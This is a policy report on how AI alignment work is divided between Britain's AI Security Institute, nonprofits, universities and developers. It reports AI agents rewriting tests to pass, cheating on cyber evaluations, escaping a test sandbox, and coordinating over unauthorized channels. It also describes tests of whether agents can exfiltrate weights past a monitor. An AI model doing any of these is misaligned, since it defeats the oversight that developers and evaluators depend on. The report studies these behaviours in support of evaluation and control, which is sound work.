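# Dividing AI Alignment Work Between Government Evaluators and Independent Research Institutions

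## The work, and the institutions that could do it

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Government testing bodies, nonprofits, universities and the companies that build the most capable models all do some of this work, and nobody is in charge of dividing it among them. The division results from many separate decisions, such as a minister setting a budget, a foundation approving a grant, or a research director choosing what the next few hires will do. Skilled staff and money are limited, and access to the models depends largely on the companies that own them, so an organization that takes on one kind of work usually has to leave another to somebody else.

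Alignment work is far from finished. In a letter that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited in November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". AISI knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself the preceding summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond what their operators intended, the UK's minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another incident, hundreds of agents coordinated for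 several days over a channel they were not meant to have. All the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan judged that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them, so they are stronger evidence that agents stray from their instructions than that good controls fail to contain them.

Even a well-funded body cannot respond to all of this at once. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want AISI to support private testing firms and lead research on verifying what AI developers do. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff and advise it not to become a research funder. Yet AISI already offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, partly through a scheme called the Alignment Project. Whether making these grants is a distraction for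 a small team or the best use of its time depends on what the work is and who else could do it.

### The kinds of work

The most direct alignment work changes how a model behaves. Suppose a researcher at a developer (a company that trains the most capable models) finds that a model being trained to fix software bugs has learnt to rewrite the tests so that they pass without the bug being fixed. Training rewards passing tests, so cheating gets the same reward as a real fix. The researcher might add hidden tests that the model cannot edit, retrain a copy, and compare how often the old and new copies cheat. An outsider could discover the cheating and try remedies on a smaller model, but only the developer can change the training of the model it will release.

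An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one that is closely relevant to alignment. The evaluators give an AI system a legitimate task and watch whether it can also smuggle out a model's weights, the learnt numbers that make up the model, without a second language model detecting it. To run such a test, they build imitation websites and networks, put the system through them many times, and read the logs to see how each attempt failed or succeeded. The test is one of 50 that assess whether a system could copy itself across the internet. The institute designed the set by breaking that ability into smaller ones and testing them separately, so it can detect some of them before a system has the full ability.

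Much of the skill in evaluating a model is knowing what a test score leaves out. AISI has built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks, which it can run quickly before a model's release, but it found that they often miss the upper limit of a model's ability. It therefore also has teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists work with the model by hand to see how much a sophisticated attacker could get from it. Another test measures compliance with criminal requests, using a language model to sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusal. AISI acknowledges that this test covers only text and single exchanges, so it cannot show whether a user could wear down a refusal over a long conversation. Tests also go out of date as models improve, and one that was hard for last year's models may be of little use for evaluating this year's. AISI's results from May 2026, which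 Narayan cited to Parliament, showed that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every five months, or growing about fivefold in a year.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher might collect a few hundred answers that a model gave truthfully and a few hundred that it gave under an instruction to lie, record the activations behind each, and fit a simple classifier that multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total separates lies from truths on new topics, the researcher has found a possible internal sign of deception. The researcher then alters the activations along the same pattern to see whether the model's answers change, because the classifier might have picked up something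 that merely accompanies lying, such as the wording of the instruction. All of this requires white-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. Anyone can have this access to models whose weights are free to download, but the developer decides who gets it for other models.

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on when people can trust or supervise an AI system, done largely without experiments on current models. A typical subject is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who is less capable than either. Suppose the judge can check any single step of an argument but doesn't have time to check them all. If every false conclusion rests on at least one false step, an honest debater can win by pointing to that step, and the judge only has to check that one. Theorists try to prove this from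 explicit assumptions, then look for the assumption most likely to fail in practice. One known weakness is that a dishonest debater may build an argument so complicated that the honest debater is sure it contains an error but can't find it.

Kinds of work do not correspond neatly to kinds of institution. When Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, joined in April 2024, most of its technical work was evaluation. But Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he spent most of his own time on conceptual work. This involved safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and mapping how those arguments must change as models grow more capable. He joined because he thought progress on safety, both theoretical and experimental, was too slow for the pace of AI, so governments needed to know about the unsolved problems in the meantime.

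### State evaluators

A state evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain created the first, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Alignment stayed on the institute's list of research areas. AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but in July 2026 the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

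AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put its technical staff at over a hundred. DSIT's spending plans (2025) gave it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its operations at about their existing scale. On 24 October 2026 the government announced a wider package in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported the institute's share as £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget.

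Whatever its funding, AISI can test leading models before release only because the developers agree to it. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to compel them, and Parliament would have to pass a law to create one. They also report that access lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Members of Parliament had already begun to question the voluntary arrangement. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the government whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering statutory requirements. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

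The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. It was announced in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest change matches a wider change of vocabulary at NIST, whose general web page on the field is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017). According to the page, the work still consists of research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards. The centre started small, with $10 million in funding for 2024/25, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison of the new bodies by the Brussels think tank CFG. The comparison grouped it with AISI as a body that relied on developers'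 voluntary commitments.

Similar organisations exist in ten other countries, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but their structures differ despite their shared label. In 2024 CFG found Japan's inside an agency that promotes information technology, and Singapore's in a centre that the government had set up in 2022 to work on digital trust. France had divided the work between a national computer science institute, Inria, and a metrology laboratory, LNE. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models as the others do, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, so it can require things of developers that AISI can only request. CFG doubted that one office could do both jobs well, since developers may confide less in a tester that can also penalise them. The office was only a few months old when CFG made this prediction, and CFG thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about which design works.

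### Nonprofits, universities and developers

Outside government, a few small organisations specialise in testing models. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks for signs that a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri class Apollo as a firm, though people often list it with the nonprofits. The distinction matters to a funder who wants to know whether an evaluator depends on selling its services. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds open tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them, so its work covers both evaluation and interpretability. These groups can hire quickly and choose their own subjects. Like AISI, they need a developer's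 consent to test a model before its release.

University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, work more on interpretability and theory than on testing unreleased models. Their researchers publish openly, can work on a question for years, and train many of the people other organizations hire. They rarely have the computing power to train a model close to the leading ones, so they tend to experiment on smaller models or those with downloadable weights. In this report, an "independent research institution" is a university group or nonprofit that does alignment research outside both government and the developers.

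Unlike the other institutions, the safety teams at developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have full access to the most capable models, the computers to run large experiments, and a say in how the next model is trained. They also work for businesses with products to sell. Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government, writes that most people in these companies mean well but are under constant market pressure to put speed before caution. He also worries that safety work inside a developer can speed up AI progress, for instance by making models more useful. He thinks the benefits outweigh this risk in many cases, though the argument left him uneasy. Irving has worked on both sides, but as an evaluator's chief scientist he has some reason to favour evaluators over developers.

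The candidate institutions are less separate than an organisation chart suggests, because people move among all of them and some share tools. AISI's technical staff come from companies, universities and nonprofits, and its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of machine learning. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

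### Older institutions as a guide

The state evaluators are about three years old. In that time AISI has worked under three prime ministers, in two departments and under two names. Officials can learn something about political turbulence from that record, but little about how an evaluator fares over decades. Governments have faced a similar choice before, over measurement, aircraft and basic science, and those arrangements lasted long enough to show their weaknesses. The following chapters return to three of them. Unlike a weight on a scale, an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so each comparison holds only where the feature that made the older institution work is also present in AI.

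A standards laboratory maintains units of measurement and tests products or methods against them. Britain founded the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in 1900, and the United States founded the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901. A factory checks its gauges against those of a calibration laboratory, which checks its own against the national standard, and the national laboratories compare their standards with one another. NIST also accredits testing laboratories and sells reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition that other laboratories use to test their instruments. Standards laboratories have no products of their own to defend, and they generally leave regulators to decide whether a product may be sold. DSIT's plans for 2025/26 allocated £130 million to the National Measurement System, which funds NPL and its sister laboratories. That is about twice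 AISI's budget. The American centre and part of the French one are housed in institutions of this type.

A government research establishment is a state-owned laboratory that does research and testing for a department. The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, which took that name in 1918, served the British ministries responsible for aviation. Its predecessor also designed aircraft, until private manufacturers complained of competing with the state and the government limited Farnborough to research and testing. It had a large permanent staff and expensive equipment, ready when a minister needed an answer. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, its engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until metal fatigue tore the cabin open. The government later merged the establishment with others,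 and in 2001 it split the resulting organisation into a company, QinetiQ, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which AISI counts among its partners.

In publicly funded university science, the state pays and researchers largely choose the questions. Ministers set the total budget and broad priorities, while panels of other scientists judge individual proposals. In Britain this convention is called the Haldane principle, and Parliament wrote it into law in 2017. The US National Science Foundation has worked in a similar way since 1950. Researchers publish what they find, and rivals try to repeat it or show it is wrong. This is by far the largest of the three arrangements. UK Research and Innovation, the main British funding agency, had £8.8 billion in 2025/26 according to DSIT, more than 130 times as much as AISI, though some of it goes to businesses and research institutes.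 In exchange, the state gives up control over what is studied. A minister could tell Farnborough to find out why an airliner had crashed, but cannot order a university group to take up a particular question.

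## Deciding what kind of institution a piece of work needs

A task can fail because it went to the wrong kind of institution. A university group may wait a year for permission to examine a model and never get it. A company's researchers may notice an early sign of trouble but have to work on the next product instead of investigating. Whoever assigns the work can foresee many of these failures by asking six questions about the task before looking at who has offered to do it.

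- Does it need secret information? To judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know how people make nerve agents, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Developers also keep their training methods secret, for commercial reasons.
- Does it need white-box access, and to which model? A freely downloadable model is enough for a first study of how models represent lies, but not for checking a particular unreleased one.
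- Does it need public authority? Only the state can compel a company to hand something over, and only if the law gives it that power. Other work needs official standing without compulsion, such as advising ministers during an international negotiation.
- Does it need freedom to choose problems? When nobody knows which approach will work, a manager who picks one for the whole team may pick badly.
- How long must the funding last? A round of tests before a release may take weeks. A theory may take years to reach the point where anyone can tell whether it is useful.
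- Can anyone measure the result? An evaluator can report how many hours it took to get past a safeguard. No such figure exists for a better definition of honesty.

An institution without the necessary clearance, access or authority can't do the task, however good its staff are. Freedom, funding and measurement are matters of degree, and economists have useful things to say about them.

### Who should pay

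The usual case for public funding of research goes back to the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). A company that pays for a basic discovery keeps only part of its value, because rivals learn from it and patents protect ideas poorly. Companies therefore spend less on basic research than its value to society would justify. Suppose a method for detecting deception would cost £10 million to develop and save each of six developers £4 million. No single developer would pay for it, although together they would save £24 million.

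Some alignment work also makes a product better. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that developers already have strong reasons to make their systems do what customers want, so a government or foundation that funds this work may only replace money the companies would have spent. It advises public funders to start with the projects that reduce large-scale risks the most relative to how much they improve the product. As its budget grows, a funder can move on to projects where the two effects are more balanced.

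Their example from GPT-4 shows how the effects can occur separately. OpenAI first trained an early version to be as helpful as possible, and an outside tester found that it would go along with any request, however vicious. A further round of training taught the model to refuse. But OpenAI paid for that round too, presumably because a chatbot that suggests assassination targets would hurt its business. Companies are more likely to neglect work on failures that customers wouldn't notice or that would mainly harm other people. A funder can only estimate what a company would have done anyway, and the estimate will be least reliable for companies that disclose little about their safety research.

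### Freedom or direction

Even when the public ought to pay for research, a government could give the money to a company. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, point out that Nelson and Arrow's argument for public funding doesn't explain why the work should happen in a university. They base their explanation on who decides what a researcher works on. In their model, university researchers decide for themselves, while managers decide for researchers at firms.

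A researcher who has studied a problem will prefer either a practical line of work, which might solve it, or some other line, which won't. Let α be the chance that the researcher prefers the practical line, p the chance that the practical line succeeds, and V the value of success. A researcher directed to take the practical line produces an average value of pV, while one free to choose produces αpV, which is (1 − α)pV less.

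Direction has a cost too, because researchers dislike working on a line they wouldn't have chosen. Let z be the compensation they want when that happens. It happens with probability 1 − α, so a firm has to offer (1 − α)z more in salary than a university does. Freedom is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − α)pV < (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pV < z.

With α = 0.5, p = 0.4 and z = 10, the firm pays an extra 5 per researcher, and the two arrangements break even at V = 25. Freedom is better below that value and direction is better above it. The break-even value doesn't depend on α, although arguments about academic freedom are often about whether academics choose useful problems. When researchers would often choose the useful line anyway, directing them adds less value, but they also ask for less extra pay because they give up little by taking orders. The salary difference here is only half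 of z, so an official who mistakes it for z will underestimate the break-even value. If the difference were 10 with the same α, z would be 20 and the break-even value would be 50.

Most research takes several stages, and success at an early stage is valuable only because it allows the next to be attempted. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. If the chance that the last nine all succeed is one in a thousand, success at the first is worth roughly $10 million. The same effect appears in a three-stage project with the numbers above, a final value of 100 and a basic salary of 1. The value of succeeding at each stage is the larger of the two net gains at the next stage.

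| Stage | Value of succeeding | Net gain with direction | Net gain with freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 100 | 34 | 19 |
| Second | 34 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| First | 7.6 | −2.96 | 0.52 |

A firm should run the second and third stages, but it would lose money on the first. A university can make the first stage worthwhile because its researchers cost less. Aghion and colleagues also give a longer example, with eight stages, in which several researchers can try independently. The project has a 7.8% chance of succeeding if a university runs the first three stages, but only 4.4% if a firm takes over after the first, because high salaries lead the firm to hire only about two people for the second. The example sets university pay at zero, which exaggerates the difference.

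Firms may also neglect promising research that takes longer. If an idea could lead either to a product in two steps or to something more valuable in five, the longer route may be worth funding at university salaries but not at a firm's higher ones. The firm then puts everyone on the shorter route.

To estimate z, Aghion and colleagues cite a study by the economist Scott Stern of biologists with several job offers, in which jobs that allowed less scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% more. They think this understates the advantage of universities, since some scientists wouldn't join a firm at any salary and a firm must also pay the people who direct its researchers. Salaries in AI would be a poor guide to z because some of the extra pay at developers reflects competition for scarce skills, and because a researcher who wants to study the largest models may have more real choice inside a company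 than at a university that can't afford to run them.

The model compares universities with firms, so applying it to a state laboratory is an inference. A state laboratory can direct its staff, as a firm does, but public pay scales may prevent it from compensating them for being directed. It then depends on people who value other parts of the job, such as influence on policy or access to secret work. If a government wants such a laboratory to do early-stage research, it could let some staff choose their own problems, which would make that part of the laboratory more like a university.

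Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for alignment. The first is that the manager knows which line of research is practical. Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work for much more capable systems, and direction is worth less when the manager is guessing. The second is that timing doesn't matter. If a solution is useful only before a certain kind of AI system arrives, a free researcher's detour does more harm than the formula allows. The first point favors freedom and the second favors direction, so the choice depends on how confident the manager can reasonably be.

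### Measurable work crowds out the rest

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how rewarding one part of a job can damage another. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between several tasks, and the employer can measure performance on only some of them. On a fixed salary, the worker may do a reasonable amount of each. A bonus for the measurable tasks gives the worker a reason to shift attention away from the others. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching students to speak clearly. The employer may do better to pay no bonus, or to give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else.

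The same thing can happen to a whole organisation. Suppose a state evaluator has to test every major model before its release and also find out why its tests miss certain kinds of deception. Ministers and developers will notice a late test report within days, but they may not notice for years that nobody has worked on the harder question of why the tests fail. Even without bonuses, managers will tend to move people to whichever reports are late. A research director can protect the slower work by giving it separate staff and a budget that the testing team can't borrow from.

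Separation has a drawback when doing one task helps with the other. By working with models by hand, AISI's specialists learn where its automated tests fall short, and a research team that never tested anything might lose that knowledge. Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies most strongly when time spent on one task contributes little to the other.

### How Britain divided its defence laboratories

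Around the turn of the century, the British Ministry of Defence had to decide what kind of institution its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which employed thousands of people, should become. DERA, which included the former Farnborough establishment, advised on buying equipment, did research and ran the ranges where the forces tested weapons. The ministry's research budget had fallen by over 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, according to *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. DERA's managers doubted that the agency could maintain its range of expertise on the remaining budget.

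In 1997 DERA's chief executive, John Chisholm, put forward five options for its future, including having leading universities manage its laboratories and giving up any work that the defence industry could do. DERA compared the options by their effect on the business, the risks to those who relied on it and the likely return to the Treasury. It recommended either the university scheme or a partnership with private investors, but only the partnership was expected to bring the Treasury much more than leaving DERA as it was. The government chose the partnership in 1998 and included £250 million of expected proceeds in its spending plans. It decided only later which of DERA's functions should stay in government.

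The ministry and DERA's managers first wanted to privatise nearly everything. They dropped that plan in 1999, mainly because the US Department of Defense was worried about private control of sensitive areas, including the teams that worked with foreign laboratories. Under the replacement plan, called Core Competence, around three-quarters of DERA would become a company. Baroness Symons, the procurement minister, told the Lords in July 2000 that the plan separated functions "best performed within a private sector company" from those best performed wholly within government. She said that just under 3,000 staff would stay in government (Hansard, 2000).

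The word "best" was vague, but Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, had been more specific a month earlier. He said the part kept in government would do work that had to be done there, give the ministry impartial advice and manage research with other countries (Hansard, 22 June 2000). American officials had asked for assurances that information shared between governments would stay protected. The main tests were therefore secrecy and public authority, because the ministry could not easily give a company its allies' secrets or ask one to represent Britain in talks between governments.

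*The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory Trading Fund Order 2001* (2001) gave legal effect to the split. The new government laboratory, Dstl, kept chemical and biological defence, radiological protection, the Centre for Defence Analysis, the research information centre and two smaller groups for chemical, electronic and integrated systems. Seven other divisions left its fund, including those for sensors, information systems and future technology. Assets of about £395 million went with them, compared with £180 million for the part that stayed. Dstl still describes its task as sustaining capabilities that "must remain in government" while helping industry and universities develop others.

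Testing was harder to assign to one side of the division. The ministry depended on DERA's ranges and instruments to find out whether equipment worked, but it placed them with the company, QinetiQ, without inviting other bids. Officials independent of the privatisation team had reviewed the options. The ministry had known since 1998 that the sites needed expensive modernisation, and in 2003 QinetiQ signed a contract to run them for 25 years.

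QinetiQ now had to give the ministry independent advice on equipment while seeking work from the companies that made it. The ministry barred defence manufacturers from buying into QinetiQ before its flotation and required QinetiQ to report every potential conflict of interest. It reported more than 310 in five years. In 43% of these cases, QinetiQ had to set up a "firewall", with separate teams, computers and files for the advisers and the bidders. The ministry saw no real conflict in 36%, and QinetiQ dropped the commercial work in the remaining 21%.

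The National Audit Office judged in 2007 that these protections appeared to be working as intended. However, nobody independently checked that the firewalls held, apart from a committee of QinetiQ's own board on which the ministry had an observer. The ministry's internal auditors had only recently agreed to examine the system. Five years without a known scandal is some evidence that the system worked, but a failed firewall could easily have gone unnoticed.

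Pricing was another problem with the testing contract. It fixed prices for five years and required renegotiation every five years after that, and from the tenth year QinetiQ could end the contract if it disliked the outcome. In its 2008 *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, the Public Accounts Committee noted that no other supplier could provide the services. Auditors advised the ministry to judge prices by QinetiQ's own past costs and by what testing cost abroad. The ministry could measure the tests it received but had little to compare their price with. Lord Rothschild had urged ministries in 1971 to act as customers for applied research, but having only one possible supplier weakens a customer's position.

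For research, even measuring the output was difficult. The National Audit Office couldn't tell whether privatisation had brought lower prices or better service, because results took a long time to appear, the ministry had not finished working out how to measure them, and it had no way to compare QinetiQ's performance with DERA's. Auditors called the overall value for money "mixed". The sale had made an important business more secure and had brought in £576 million by then, but it was still unclear whether the ministry would keep getting good independent advice.

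Chisholm, who had proposed the options, became QinetiQ's chief executive. When the company floated on the stock market in 2006, the shares he had bought for about £130,000 were worth £26 million. The auditors noted that DERA's top managers stood to gain from private investment and that the ministry had not sought an independent check of their case for it. The ministry saw no need for one because this was a policy decision. Chisholm told the auditors that he had warned of large gains for managers. Whatever anyone's motives, it is unwise to let people who may profit from one answer supply most of the analysis.

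A single supplier is less likely to control the equipment in AI testing than in defence, because copying testing software costs far less than building a missile range. But if a developer admits only one outside tester, a government that wants that model tested still has nobody else to turn to. Developers also have reason to ask who could inherit the information they show a state evaluator if its ownership changes. Defence companies had shared designs freely with DERA because they saw it as part of the ministry, and then learned that it was about to become a competitor. The ministry and DERA had to trace the origins of 148,000 records, and the companies still doubted the result.

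### How the answer changes as a risk becomes real

DERA's functions had existed for decades when ministers divided them, whereas much alignment work concerns dangers that may not have appeared yet. This affects what an institution can do. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave AISI and start a nonprofit for alignment research, Irving places risks on a range from those "present today" to those that have "yet to appear".

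The danger at the near end is that someone will get around a model's safeguards and use it to help make a biological weapon. Developers broadly agree on how this could happen and have put defences in place, so AISI can try to break them. The task is well defined, and success is fairly easy to recognise.

Losing control of an AI system is harder to test for, because experts disagree about how likely it is and what it would look like. When AISI began research on controlling systems that might work against their operators, no developer had defences it could attack, so it had to build simulated ones and try to defeat them. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced monitors that check an AI system's actions after it has taken them. An evaluator can now study some real defences, so a task that began as research has become more like testing. Irving thinks alignment itself is even harder to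 define.

Irving also changed his mind about where alignment research should happen. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a developer. He still thinks some of it is easiest to do there, particularly work that needs full white-box access to the most capable models or full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But he now says he had greatly underrated what independent researchers could do. He argues that safety teams at developers tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, which he attributes to their natural advantages, company culture and some groupthink, and he doubts that these strategies will be enough.

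Irving's explanation is partly psychological, but Aghion and colleagues' model predicts something similar without any psychology. A developer's researchers are expensive, so a sensible manager would assign them to whatever is closest to producing results. If that is much of the cause, urging safety teams to be more open-minded will change little, and funding other approaches elsewhere will do more. Irving has worked for both developers and government, but he was about to found the kind of organisation he recommends. He also doesn't list the neglected strategies or show that any of them works.

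He also writes that some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some is good because it is an independent group of talented researchers. In his first days there, he helped get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. A university researcher would seldom have had that opportunity. Being in government adds much less to a mathematical result about debate. For projects of the second type, a minister should ask whether a university or nonprofit could do the work as well, and whether AISI's place in government is more useful for something else.

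### Five tasks compared

The table applies the six questions to five tasks of the kinds already described. The last row gives the institution that should normally lead, though others may contribute. Two of the tasks are likely to move to a different institution over time. The test of an agent's monitors will need more confidential access once developers have real monitors to test. The search for internal signs of lying can start on free models at a university, but someone must eventually repeat it on the models that companies release, which requires the developer to take part or give others access.

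The value of a proof about debate is hard to measure, even if a computer can check every step, because it is hard to judge whether the proof's assumptions will hold for real systems. A funder who paid per theorem would probably get more theorems, chosen because they were easy to prove.

| | Retrain a model that cheats on coding tests | Try to break safeguards against biological misuse | Test whether an agent can evade its monitors | Find internal signs of lying | Prove when debate can be trusted |
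|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret information | Training methods | Weapons knowledge and details of the safeguards | Little at first; details of real monitors later | Little for free models | None |
| White-box access | Full, with control of training | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | None |
| Public authority | None | Official standing; legal powers if developers refuse access | Little in simulations; useful for unreleased systems | None | None |
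| Freedom to choose problems | Little | Little | Some | A good deal | A great deal |
| Length of funding | Months | A permanent team, with short projects | A few years | Several years | Many years |
| Measurable result | Mostly, by how often it cheats | Mostly, by the effort needed to break them | Partly, since the simulation may be unrealistic | Partly, since a signal may fail on new models | Correctness, but seldom usefulness |
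| Who should lead | Developer | State evaluator | State evaluator or specialist nonprofit | University or nonprofit, then developer | University or nonprofit |

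## Who should run evaluations

A state evaluator should normally lead an attempt to break a model's biological safeguards, but it need not do every part itself. An evaluation has six steps: choosing a threat, building tasks that represent it, drawing out the model's full ability, running the test, scoring the results and reporting them. A body that suits one step can be a poor choice for the next. For example, a chemist who knows which stage of making a nerve agent defeats most amateurs may have no idea how to keep several hundred AI agents running overnight.

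### The six steps

Governments have their clearest advantage in choosing which threats to test for. Intelligence agencies know something about which groups want a weapon and what has stopped them so far, and they can't share that with a university. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state evaluators have unique expertise in building such information into tests. AISI is describing its own value here, but it is hard to see who else could do this. But a state evaluator has less freedom than an independent institution to pursue a threat that ministers find uninteresting or awkward. AISI's first tests covered effects on society as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and a government could shorten that list.

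Building the tasks is slow. Each one has to resemble the real threat, have a solution, and give a result someone can check. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent thousands of hours on its first sets. In early 2024, with only two dozen researchers, it was already working with 22 partner organisations, according to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Dstl and similar laboratories can supply people who understand weapons. Many experts in breaking into computer networks work in industry, and although AISI has recruited well, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than private employers.

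Evaluators call the third step elicitation. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt or another tool might have led to success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while one who allows 20 has an 88% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed both its measured ability and the apparent speed of AI progress.

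The developer knows its own model best and has the most computing power, but it may be satisfied with a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. A state evaluator has no product to protect, and developers trust one such evaluator, AISI, enough to let it switch off safety filters. But state evaluators lack time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of computing.

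Evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although selected American organisations could use the model. AISI had tested the model's predecessor, and neither side explained the change. The US framework for testing models' hacking ability is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

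In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the right answer through a loophole the designers left by accident has not shown the skill they wanted to measure, so counting successes is not enough and someone has to read the logs. A university statistician can do much of this as well as a civil servant can, but judging whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon may take a specialist with security clearance.

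A state evaluator can brief a minister on its results, including secret findings, the day they are ready, but the public may have to wait longer. AISI tested more than 30 leading models in its first two years but mostly kept the results within government and the AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A nonprofit is usually freer to publish but has a harder time reaching ministers. AISI can only advise, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to impose requirements on developers.

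The state's special advantages therefore lie mostly in knowing what to test for and in getting somebody to act on the results. Other institutions can do much of the work in between, as long as someone makes their results comparable.

### How NIST tested search software

NIST solved a version of this problem for text-search software. In 1992, with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it started an annual contest for such software called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Researchers had mostly tested their systems on small document collections, often under different conditions, so they had trouble telling whose method was better. Twenty-five university and company groups took part in the first year, and 66 in 1999.

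NIST sent every group the same documents, mostly newspaper articles and government papers, and then 50 new questions. Each group ran its software on its own computers, so NIST never needed access to it. For each question, the group returned up to 1,000 documents, with the most promising first.

The main collection in 1999 held more than half a million documents, so reading all of them for 50 questions would have required over 25 million judgements. To score the answers, NIST instead pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of results for each question. The sets overlapped so much that the average pool held about 1,700 documents, out of a possible 7,100. Assessors, many of them retired intelligence analysts, read every document in the pool and marked it relevant or irrelevant. NIST counted any document outside the pool as irrelevant.

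Suppose the assessors find four relevant documents for one question. A system ranks three of them first, third and sixth, and misses the fourth. The share of relevant documents up to each of those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. Adding these shares and dividing by four gives the system's average precision, 0.54. Now suppose the system is new and contributed nothing to the pool, and that its second document was also relevant but no assessor had read it. Its score should have been 0.73. Pooling can therefore penalise a system for finding relevant documents that earlier systems missed.

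TREC was much better at ranking systems than at measuring how good each one was. Justin Zobel, a computer scientist, estimated in 1998 that the pools had probably missed 30–50% of the relevant documents. But when he rescored each system without the documents that only its own group had contributed, the scores usually changed little. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had other assessors repeat the judgements. Two assessors typically agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either had marked relevant, yet the ranking of the systems stayed almost the same.

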